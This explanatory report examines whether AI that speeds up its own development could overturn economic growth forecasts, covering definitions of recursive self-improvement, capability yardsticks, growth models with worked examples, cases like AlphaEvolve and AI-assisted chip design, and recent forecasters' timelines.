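# Could self-improving AI overturn economic forecasts, and what would show that it is happening?

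## The feedback loop and the forecasts it could upset

Recursive self-improvement is when artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up the development of later AI. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described the extreme case, in which a machine cleverer than any person could design better machines and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Researchers still use his phrase for a loop in which each round of progress comes faster than the last, until it hits a physical or other limit. Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, gave an example in the Harvard Gazette interview *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026). If someone asks an AI to create a better child, then asks the child to do the same, the descendants may look quite unlike the original AI after a few generations.

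The idea that AI could speed up its own improvement was a thought experiment for decades, but it has become a practical matter because the companies that build the most capable models now use them in their own research. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, studied one of these companies, Anthropic, from the inside. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's recent progress has been roughly twice as fast as before, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Meanwhile, economists publish growth forecasts that assume a pace of AI improvement set in advance. If AI comes to determine that pace itself, the forecasts could be wrong about the timing of growth by some years, or wrong about the kind of growth to expect.

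### Building a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their day. Nearly all are now large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting results, deciding what to try next).

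The work starts with an idea, such as a change to the model's architecture or a cheaper way to train it, which engineers turn into code. A full training run occupies many chips for weeks or months, so they test the idea on small models first. The computing power used in these trials is called experiment compute. Ideas that work in the trials go into the full run, which begins with pretraining. In this stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug or solving a maths problem, a grader scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the model so that it does more of what scored well. The total number of calculations in pretraining and reinforcement learning is the training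 compute. Finally, in evaluation, staff test what the model can do and whether it is safe to release, and the results help them choose what to try next.

AI now contributes to every one of these steps, but very unevenly, and it contributes most to writing code. By Anthropic's own count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

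Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI's research team, had spent months cutting the time it took to train a small chatbot to just over two hours. In March 2026, as an experiment, he handed the job to an AI agent, a program in which a model acts on its own over many steps. After a week the agent had cut the time to one hour and 39 minutes, an 18% improvement on his own work, according to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* Among other changes, it had picked better starting values and widened the stretch of text the model attends to. Karpathy thought none of the changes particularly novel, but he had missed them. The task suited the agent because the chatbot was about as capable as a model from 2019 and progress could be measured by timing the training.

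In full-scale training, AI's role looks more like skilled troubleshooting. When an upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging flag in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two or three days. South Korea's Kyunghyang Shinmun reported in *인간 없어도 AI가 알아서 다 한다?* that OpenAI said its model GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the post-training (the stages after pretraining, including reinforcement learning) of a smaller model, Luna, with people still involved. In evaluation, Anthropic uses Claude to judge some of its own measurements of Claude, which is convenient but also a reason to treat those measurements with a little care.

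AI's progress is hardest to judge at the step of coming up with ideas. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, began designing algorithms in May 2025, and one of them sped up the training of Google's Gemini model by 1%. Anthropic tried to test judgement more directly, using 129 moments when a researcher had gone off on a detour. It showed various models only the work up to that point, and had a separate Claude decide whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better next step. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But at these moments the researcher had room to do better. On 127 others, where the researcher's move was already strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. So people still choose most of what is worth working on. They also negotiate for data and decide how to divide scarce chips between paying customers,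 training and experiments.

### Three meanings of one phrase

Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, gathered definitions from more than two dozen publications and found that most of the terms were never reused after they were coined. AI companies also disagree, according to Mint's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* Some count any contribution by AI to a model's improvement, while others count only fully autonomous work. Forecasters need to distinguish three situations.

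In one sense of self-improvement, AI is an assistant that speeds up people's work, while people still set the goals and do much of the work themselves. Dean Ball (2026), in *Iron Makes Iron*, calls this "weak recursion" and considers it the historical norm. For example, smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. (Ball works at OpenAI but was writing for himself.) AI has been improving itself in this sense for years, but knowing that is of little use to a forecaster, because past trends already include whatever help AI gave.

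In another, AI automates most research tasks while people choose the direction and check the results. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has a "prosaic" version of recursive self-improvement that fits here, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of the laboratories. The research group Epoch AI has a scale for how far this has gone, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4 the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt and a human supervises. Anthropic placed 26% of its AI research at AL4 in August 2026 and none at AL5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

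Even if AI automates most of the tasks, the parts of the process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If people must do 10% of the hours in a project and AI cuts the other 90% to nothing, the project goes ten times faster, and improving the AI further can't speed it up any more. Anthropic has already met a mild form of this limit, because human review of code became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more of it.

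The remaining meaning is AI that builds its successor unaided, which Clark calls "maximalist" and Ball "strong recursion". Anthropic uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for this, and says nobody has achieved it. Ball sees almost no evidence of it in what the companies have disclosed. It would arrive in stages, for which Cunningham quotes three milestones from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. At "adequacy", AIs can just barely keep a field going without people. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow the field more than removing the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would speed it up. A laboratory could reach adequacy and still have no reason to work without people, because they would be adding a great deal.

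Self-improvement is usually called partial while AI assists human researchers and full once it needs none. Economic forecasts depend on the pace of progress, which is a separate question from autonomy, although I. J. Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" encourages people to treat "full" as meaning "explosive". The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive at some point but doubts that it will accelerate out of control. A laboratory without people would also slow down if each improvement were harder to find than the one before. Anthropic argues that progress could keep compounding even if Claude never learns to pick good research problems, because each researcher would be steering far more work.

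### Two yardsticks for the pace

Single benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) make poor long-run measures, because models soon score near 100% and the test stops telling them apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, gets round this by combining 41 benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI borrows the method from educational testing, where examiners want to compare students who sat different papers. If enough models have taken overlapping sets of tests, a statistical fit can work out how hard each test is and how capable each model is at the same time. In simplified form:

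expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. A model gets a high ECI by doing well on hard benchmarks.

The index's units are arbitrary. According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI chose to set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150. A model that scores 165 is therefore not 10% more capable than GPT-5 in any sense an economist could use. People watch how fast scores rise, in points per year. Anthropic has an internal version, the AECI, which it can apply to models it hasn't released. The technical paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), presents the method as a way to detect the sudden accelerations that automated AI research might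 cause. The method could show that the pace had changed, but not, by itself, that AI had caused the change.

METR's time horizon has more intuitive units. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed half the time at a task that takes a human expert two hours. To estimate the horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

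METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI can work alone, though people often misread it that way. The AI usually finishes several times faster than the person. The people used for comparison are new to the task, closer to a freelancer on the first day than to someone who knows the project. The 50% success rate is also an average over tasks with very different results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

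The figures are rough, too. One of the original study's main authors, writing for METR (2026), stressed that Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of four hours and 49 minutes had a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. The same author put more trust in the long-run trend, a doubling every six to seven months, than in the value for any one model. Two of his cautions matter for economics. Horizons for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. Estimating a research speed-up from a horizon also requires knowing how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output.

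### How a forecast can break

A long-run growth forecast usually starts from labour, capital and total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined and the standard measure of technological progress. To include AI, forecasters typically estimate how much of the economy's work it could do, how much cheaper it would make that work, and how fast firms will adopt it. With hypothetical figures, if AI could do tasks that account for 20% of all costs and make them 25% cheaper, and firms achieved half of that saving within ten years, the economy would gain 2.5% over the decade (20% × 25% × 50%), or about a quarter of a percentage point a year.

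A forecaster can dispute each number and run pessimistic and optimistic versions of the forecast, but in every version the pace of AI is set outside the model (economists call such an input exogenous). The calculation doesn't change if AI makes AI research cheaper or if AI profits pay for more chips.

In the mildest case, faster AI progress makes theforecast events happen earlier. A forecaster in 2026 might expect AI to reach some level in 2036 and firms to need four more years to put it to use, so that the economic gain arrives in 2040. If AI progresses twice as fast, it reaches that level in 2031 and the gain arrives in 2035, five years early. If firms also adopted it twice as fast, the gain would arrive seven years early. Growth then returns to its earlier rate, and correcting the forecast mostly means changing the dates.

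Growth could instead settle at a higher rate because AI keeps adding to productivity every year. An economy that grows at 2% doubles in about 35 years. At 4% it doubles in about 18, so after 35 years it is about four times its original size rather than twice, as the forecaster had expected. The forecaster can correct this by changing one number in the model, but not by shifting the dates, because the gap widens every year.

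The worst case for a forecaster is that progress feeds on itself and growth keeps getting faster, so no constant rate is right. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in a 2019 paper that Cunningham quotes, distinguish two versions. In a "Type I" growth explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. For example, if the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 years. No one expects infinite output, because something would run out first and the equation would no longer apply. But an economy could follow such a curve for many doublings before that happened, and a forecast with a fixed growth rate would be useless throughout.

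Which of these happens depends on how the loop works. If AI doubles the speed of research once and then adds nothing more, events only come earlier. Growth keeps accelerating only if each gain is big enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of the next. The gains also have to spread beyond research to the wider economy. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, also in Cunningham's collection, concluded in 2023 that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not produce one on its own.

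Views on this fall roughly into three camps. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, forecasters at the AI Futures Project whose reactions to METR's report appear on the blog thezvi, think the loop will run away, probably in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows it. Naam thinks the loop is real but would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Others, including Charles Jones, expect the economy to respond slowly however fast AI laboratories progress, because tasks that AI cannot yet do will limit total output.

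## How self-improvement differs from a gain in training efficiency

Training becomes more efficient when a developer needs less compute to reach a given level of capability. Efficiency improves every year as researchers find better architectures, cleaner data and faster ways to run the calculations, and AI now finds some of these improvements. But a gain in efficiency counts as self-improvement only if it speeds up later gains, and most don't, whether people or AI find them.

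Suppose training efficiency triples every year. A model that takes 900 units of compute to train today will take 300 units next year and 100 the year after. Then suppose an AI finds a trick that triples efficiency overnight. The same model takes 300 units today, 100 next year and 33 the year after. Each later level of efficiency arrives one year earlier, but efficiency still triples annually. On a logarithmic chart of efficiency, where steady percentage growth is a straight line, the line jumps up once and continues at its old slope.

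Economists call this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect, which changes the slope. If efficiency began to quadruple each year instead of tripling, it would be about four times the old trend after five years and about 18 times after ten. A single increase in slope is not enough for an intelligence explosion, which requires the slope to keep rising.

Even the one-year shift is a slight overestimate. If people would have found the same trick in 2028 anyway, finding it early leaves one fewer discovery for 2028, so part of the lead disappears that year.

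### Two cases of AI improving AI

AlphaEvolve is a useful case because it runs on Gemini, the model whose training it sped up. Gemini proposes programs, an automatic evaluator runs and scores them, and the best ones go into the prompt for the next round. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system found a better way to break a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces. This made the operation 23% faster but cut total training time by only 1%, because the operation is a small part of training.

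If efficiency triples every year, a 1% saving brings later dates forward by a little over three days. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. If Google gave all of that to training, it would bring those dates forward by about two more days. Just to match the assumed tripling through 1% savings alone, Google would need about 110 a year, or roughly two a week.

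The time that AlphaEvolve saves engineers may matter more. Tuning one of these low-level operations used to take experts weeks, and Google DeepMind says automated experiments now do it in days. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had found better rules for managing a computer's fast memory in two days, whereas an earlier human effort had taken months. Savings like these add to research effort, so they can change how fast later improvements arrive. But like Karpathy's experiment, they depend on a score that a computer can calculate by itself.

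AI models can also help to design the chips they run on. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its models had helped to design Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running AI models. It estimates that changes proposed by the models shrank the circuitry by about 13% in one of the chip's main calculating units and 10% in another. Its models also worked on AMD's flagship graphics processor, improving a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14% over a heavily optimised design. AMD has included some of the changes in a design that it sent for manufacturing.

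A smaller circuit has a level effect, since the chip becomes cheaper once and stays cheaper. But OpenAI describes the AMD work as roughly a year of progress in under five months, and the effect of that depends on whether the speedup repeats. If it happens only once, AMD is about seven months ahead of where it would have been. If AMD can fit every later year of progress into five months as well, design improves 2.4 times as fast from now on, which is a growth effect. The process is self-reinforcing only if each new model shortens the five months further.

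The claim comes from OpenAI, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* qualified it with "allegedly". Some evidence suggests newer models are better at the work. When OpenAI asked its models to speed up a small open-source processor, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra on a similar budget, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 发布芯片设计最新成果*. But this processor is far simpler than a flagship GPU, and a doubled score on it doesn't mean the next GPU will take half as long.

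Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* that the Jalapeño chip took nine months to go from the first circuit code to a finished design ready for the factory, compared with the usual 18 months to two years. He gave much of the credit to the engineers who guided the AI. The chip still has to be made and installed, and OpenAI expected small deployments around late 2026 and a wider rollout in 2027. Faster chip design therefore helps AI research only after a long delay, whereas a better training algorithm can be used in the next training run.

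### When improvements feed back

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives a toy model that helps show when gains compound. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two AI researchers.

Suppose the second doubling takes six papers because the easy ideas have gone, and two researchers need three months to write them. The third doubling takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress slows even though the AI workforce keeps doubling. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, two researchers finish in a month and a half. If that pattern continues, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the previous one, and infinitely many doublings, including the first, would fit into eight months.

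At the break-even point, each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last. The workforce has doubled too, so each doubling takes the same amount of time.

Economists write the same idea as an equation:

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of the software. Eth and Davidson say it has doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. R is research effort, and k is a constant that sets the units.

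The exponent λ (lambda) is there because people working at the same time get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort raises the pace by only about 52%. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of the software cuts the pace by about 29% for the same effort. Dividing λ by β gives the returns to research, r, the number of times the software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

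As long as people do the research, R grows only when laboratories hire. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2, so if the workforce grows steadily, software doubles 1.2 times for each doubling of the workforce. If hiring stops, each doubling of the software takes 41% longer than the last.

Suppose AI then permanently doubles every researcher's productivity but never raises it further. The pace of software improvement jumps by 52%. But faster progress brings researchers to the harder ideas sooner, and the pace gradually falls back to what hiring can sustain. The software ends up about 2.3 times better than it would have been, and improves at the old rate. This is also a level effect, but it unfolds slowly, and in the meantime the laboratory could easily be mistaken for one whose progress feeds on itself.

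The situation changes when AI supplies the research. If the software doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI research, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives

growth rate of A = K × A^(λ−β)

where K is a new constant. If λ is bigger than β, which is the same as r being above 1, growth speeds up as the software improves. If λ is smaller, growth slows down, even though AI is doing all the research and getting better at it all the time. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

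The table shows this for λ = 0.6 and a first doubling that takes six months. "Time to the limit" is the time until software becomes infinitely good according to the equation.

| β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Sixth doubling takes | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000×) | Time to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.15 | 12 months | 10.1 years | no limit |
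| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 4.2 months | 3.7 years | 7.5 years |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.81 | 2.1 months | 2.3 years | 2.7 years |

If r is 1.2, progress accelerates, but the acceleration would be hard to notice at first. The first three doublings take just under 17 months. They would take 18 at a constant pace, so a forecaster who assumed no feedback would be wrong by only about five weeks. Doublings don't come once a month until more than six years in, when the software is about 60 million times better than at the start. If r is 2, monthly doublings arrive after a little over two years, when the software is about 400 times better. Both cases are intelligence explosions by the usual definition, but only the second reaches monthly doublings within a five-year planning period.

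Progress can also be fast when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson describe a case where r is 0.7 but the first doubling takes only a month, because so many AI researchers start work at once. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress is slowing, but the software still improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. On their very rough estimate, that is similar to the current yearly improvement in the best systems, including the contribution of extra hardware. (They assume that researchers don't get in each other's way, so λ is 1 and the doublings lengthen faster than they would in the table.) A forecaster therefore needs to know both r, which determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and the length of the first doubling, which determines the initial pace.

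### What the equation leaves out

The biggest omission is experiment compute. In the equation, doubling the number of AI researchers doubles research effort, but the new ones would have to share the chips that the laboratory already has. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, split research effort between thinking and experiments:

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

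L is the AI's labour, C is experiment compute, and α is the weight on labour, assumed to be about 0.5. If compute stays fixed, doubling the labour then raises research effort by only about 41%, and the condition for acceleration becomes λα > β instead of λ > β.

That is enough to change the results in the table. With β at 0.3, progress no longer accelerates, and the software doubles every six months. With β at 0.5, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, so progress slows down instead of accelerating. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate for r, after allowing for fixed compute, is 1.2, but they think anything from 0.4 to 3.6 is possible. Their formula also makes what they say is an important assumption, that extra thinking can always make up for missing compute to some extent.

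In practice, companies keep buying chips. If α and β are both 0.5 and compute grows steadily, AI researchers can double the software 1.5 times for every doubling of compute. A fixed number of human researchers would double it only 0.6 times. So handing the research to AI could have a growth effect without causing an explosion.

Software progress must have some ceiling, since no software will get expert-level thinking out of a pocket calculator, but nobody knows where it is. Davidson and Houlden model this by lowering r by a fixed amount with each doubling, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress then stops accelerating after a sixth of the available doublings if r starts at 1.2, and after half of them if r starts at 2. This makes a starting r just above 1 look even less dramatic, because a small fall is enough to end the acceleration. They acknowledge that this way of lowering r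 is very specific and could be too aggressive or too conservative.

The equation also assumes that every improvement takes effect immediately. Many improvements help only after the laboratory has trained a new model, which can take months, and with β at 0.3 the software is doubling every two months by the sixth doubling. Davidson and Houlden tried a version that uses some of the efficiency gains to shorten training runs so that they keep up with the pace of research, and their results changed very little. The equation also starts on the day AI takes over all the research. By then, weaker systems will already have found many of the easier improvements, leaving fewer for the AI that follows.

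Finally, A is a single number that rises smoothly in the model. In practice, an AI might become far better at writing code than at choosing experiments, and by Amdahl's law the choice of experiments would then limit overall progress. Or someone might discover a different way to build AI, and past rates of improvement would not help predict future ones. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

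### How fast training efficiency is growing

The tripling in the first example is close to several published estimates, though published estimates vary widely. Epoch AI estimated that the compute language models needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which makes training about 2.8 times as efficient each year. Eth and Davidson report the 95% confidence interval as five to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of between about 5.3 and 1.8 times. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists Epoch's estimate alongside a guess of about fourfold a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about threefold that researchers derived from the falling price of open models.

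Newer estimates of efficiency growth are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from December 2025, found faster growth than earlier work did, though the results are broadly consistent. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more. It also says that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten.

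Also in December 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. The median across capability levels was a 16-fold reduction a year. Despite the 60× in the title, the author's overall estimate for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold, which includes nearly every other estimate.

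Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI's number measures catch-up progress, which is how fast the cost of matching an existing model's capability falls. Catching up is easier than being first because a later laboratory can read about the methods that worked or train its model on a stronger model's answers. The leading laboratory can't do this, so a 16-fold yearly fall in the cost of last year's capability doesn't mean that better algorithms make the best models 16 times more efficient each year.

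In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a commenter argued that the figure was too high because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, and test questions leak into the training data. A newer, smaller model can therefore match an older one's score without being as capable. The author accepted both problems as important limitations.

They disagreed about reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. The author thought it was ordinary algorithmic progress, but allowed that it might make some comparisons unfair. For example, if a small model matches a large one only by doing far more calculation for each answer, some of the computation has moved from training to use.

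Another reason is the size of the training run, which may matter most to anyone interested in self-improvement. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They trained small models with individual improvements removed and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains would give a factor of 21.7, but when the researchers tested the improvements together they got only 7.9, because the gains overlapped.

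To explain the rest of the 22,000-fold gain, Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all of today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer saves more compute in bigger training runs. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute at a modest level of performance and about one twenty-ninth at a more demanding level. At the scale of 2017's training runs, they put its advantage at about 77-fold.

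They estimate that the switch to transformers, together with a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data, accounts for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct (measured on a logarithmic scale). This is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in their scaling experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards.

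If they are right, a yearly rate of efficiency growth depends on which model is used as the baseline. A laboratory could adopt the transformer, discover nothing else for five years, and make its training runs four times bigger every year. Its models would look more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM of the same size, as if the laboratory were still finding new algorithms, but would show no gain when compared with the first transformer. Both measurements would be correct, even though they imply very different rates of research progress.

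Epoch AI raises a related doubt about what the estimates measure, because most of the progress might come from better training data rather than new algorithms. If so, an AI that is good at inventing algorithms would be working on the smaller source of progress, unless it could also produce or select better data.

A single discovery also saves less time when efficiency is already improving quickly. If efficiency triples every year, a threefold gain brings later dates forward by a year. If it grows 16-fold every year, the same gain brings them forward by less than five months, and AlphaEvolve's 1% saving by a little over a day. A high rate is not in itself a sign of an explosion, because steady 16-fold annual growth is still a straight line on a logarithmic chart. And if much of the past growth came from ever larger training runs, AI researchers restricted to the chips they already have would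 find smaller gains than past growth would lead us to expect.

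## The case that self-improvement will run away

I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. The better machine could then design one better still. Good called the first machine to surpass people in this way "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

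The argument doesn't address speed. If each design took longer than the last, machines would still eventually surpass people, but there would be no intelligence explosion. And if every new design needs new chips, self-improvement can't go faster than the factories can be built.

Eth and Davidson avoid the factories by asking what software could do on its own. Architectures, training methods, data and scaffolding (the programs around a model that let it use tools and work through long tasks) can all improve on chips that a laboratory already has. Set out as premises, their argument is roughly this:

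1. AI becomes able to do all the AI research that people do now.
2. Shortly afterwards, it is possible to run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones today.
3. Each software improvement lets the same chips do more research, so research effort grows even if nobody buys another chip.
4. The extra effort more than makes up for the rising difficulty of the next improvement (r is above 1).
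5. No other limit, such as slow experiments or a ceiling on how good software can get, stops the process until AI is far beyond human ability.

Without the condition on r, handing research to AI would still bring a large burst of progress, but the burst would fade.

Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that we should expect AI research to be fully automated soon because much of it amounts to software engineering, which AI models already do quite well. He leaves open whether automation would only speed up the familiar kind of progress or change AI more fundamentally.

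Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained it could run a great many copies as automated AI researchers. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner imagined more than 100,000 times as many researchers as the few hundred at a leading laboratory, working day and night. He put ordinary software progress at about threefold a year, or half an order of magnitude, and thought automated researchers could achieve a decade's worth, five orders of magnitude, in one year. In his view, they would only have to speed up the existing trend.

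### From mathematics to AI research

*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) argues that AI will soon do to AI research what it has done to mathematics. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, would have said earlier in the year that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and thinks 2027 is plausible.

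He points out that in 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 models could barely solve any problems in a high-school competition, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI says that by autumn 2026 a model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. These are a short list of famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize.

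Patel, quoted on the economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, says AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years in every field where people can check the answers and give AI thousands of rounds of practice. He thinks AI research is such a field.

In an internal test that fits the pattern, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

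The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that although AI is starting to automate proof, there's very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them even less. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, and they value proofs largely for the theories they lead to. AI companies mostly want to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and they're willing to use one that nobody understands.

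Patel gives the transformer as an example. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes someone could have invented it two years before its debut in 2017. Researchers had already identified attention, its central mechanism, as a way to train in parallel and carry information across long passages. On this account, the missing step was to combine known ideas and keep trying, and Patel thinks AI is unusually good at both.

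Patel then estimates how much work an automated researcher would do. Today's AIs already work about ten times as fast as people, and they don't stop at night or at weekends. A week has 168 hours, about four times a normal working week, so each automated researcher would do over 40 times as much work as a person. He rounds this to 50.

However, 50 times as much labour would make software improve only about 3.2 times as fast, using the earlier example's values for duplicated effort and scarce experiment compute (λ = 0.6, α = 0.5). If the laboratory also ran 100 AI researchers for every person it employs, software would improve about 13 times as fast. That would still be extraordinary, but it would be a one-off increase unless r is above 1. The comparison with mathematics is evidence that AI may soon do AI research well, but much weaker evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. Smith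 similarly notes that AI went from bad arithmetic to unsolved problems in three years, and nobody counts that as an intelligence explosion.

Patel's argument also depends on progress in AI research spreading to everything else. He concedes that today's models are worse than people at almost every job, and says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel argues that improvements in learning methods tend to help with many kinds of task. Researchers built the transformer to translate text, and it turned out to be good at generating images too. He expects automated research to make as much progress in a single year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and the resulting models to be generally capable in the way people are.

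### When the forecasters expect it

The AI Futures Project publishes the most detailed forecasts. Its *AI 2027* scenario, published in 2025, described an intelligence explosion in 2027, and its forecasters have since moved their dates back and forth. They watch for three milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
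- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers without any AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is better than top experts at virtually every task and can automate all white-collar work.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's time horizons were growing faster (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August, the three shortened their forecasts only slightly (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, then gave even odds of a SAR before 2029, and Lifland's median was around 2030.

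Less than three months later, their forecasts jumped. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody substantially and deliberately slows development. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They changed their minds mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace. From that estimate, they calculate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, a speedup that came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%.

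They tried several ways of extending the data. "Research taste" in the table means skill at choosing which experiments are worth running.

| Method | When a SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, assuming exponential growth | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research AI automates | Late 2027 |
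| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model, assuming a software-only explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

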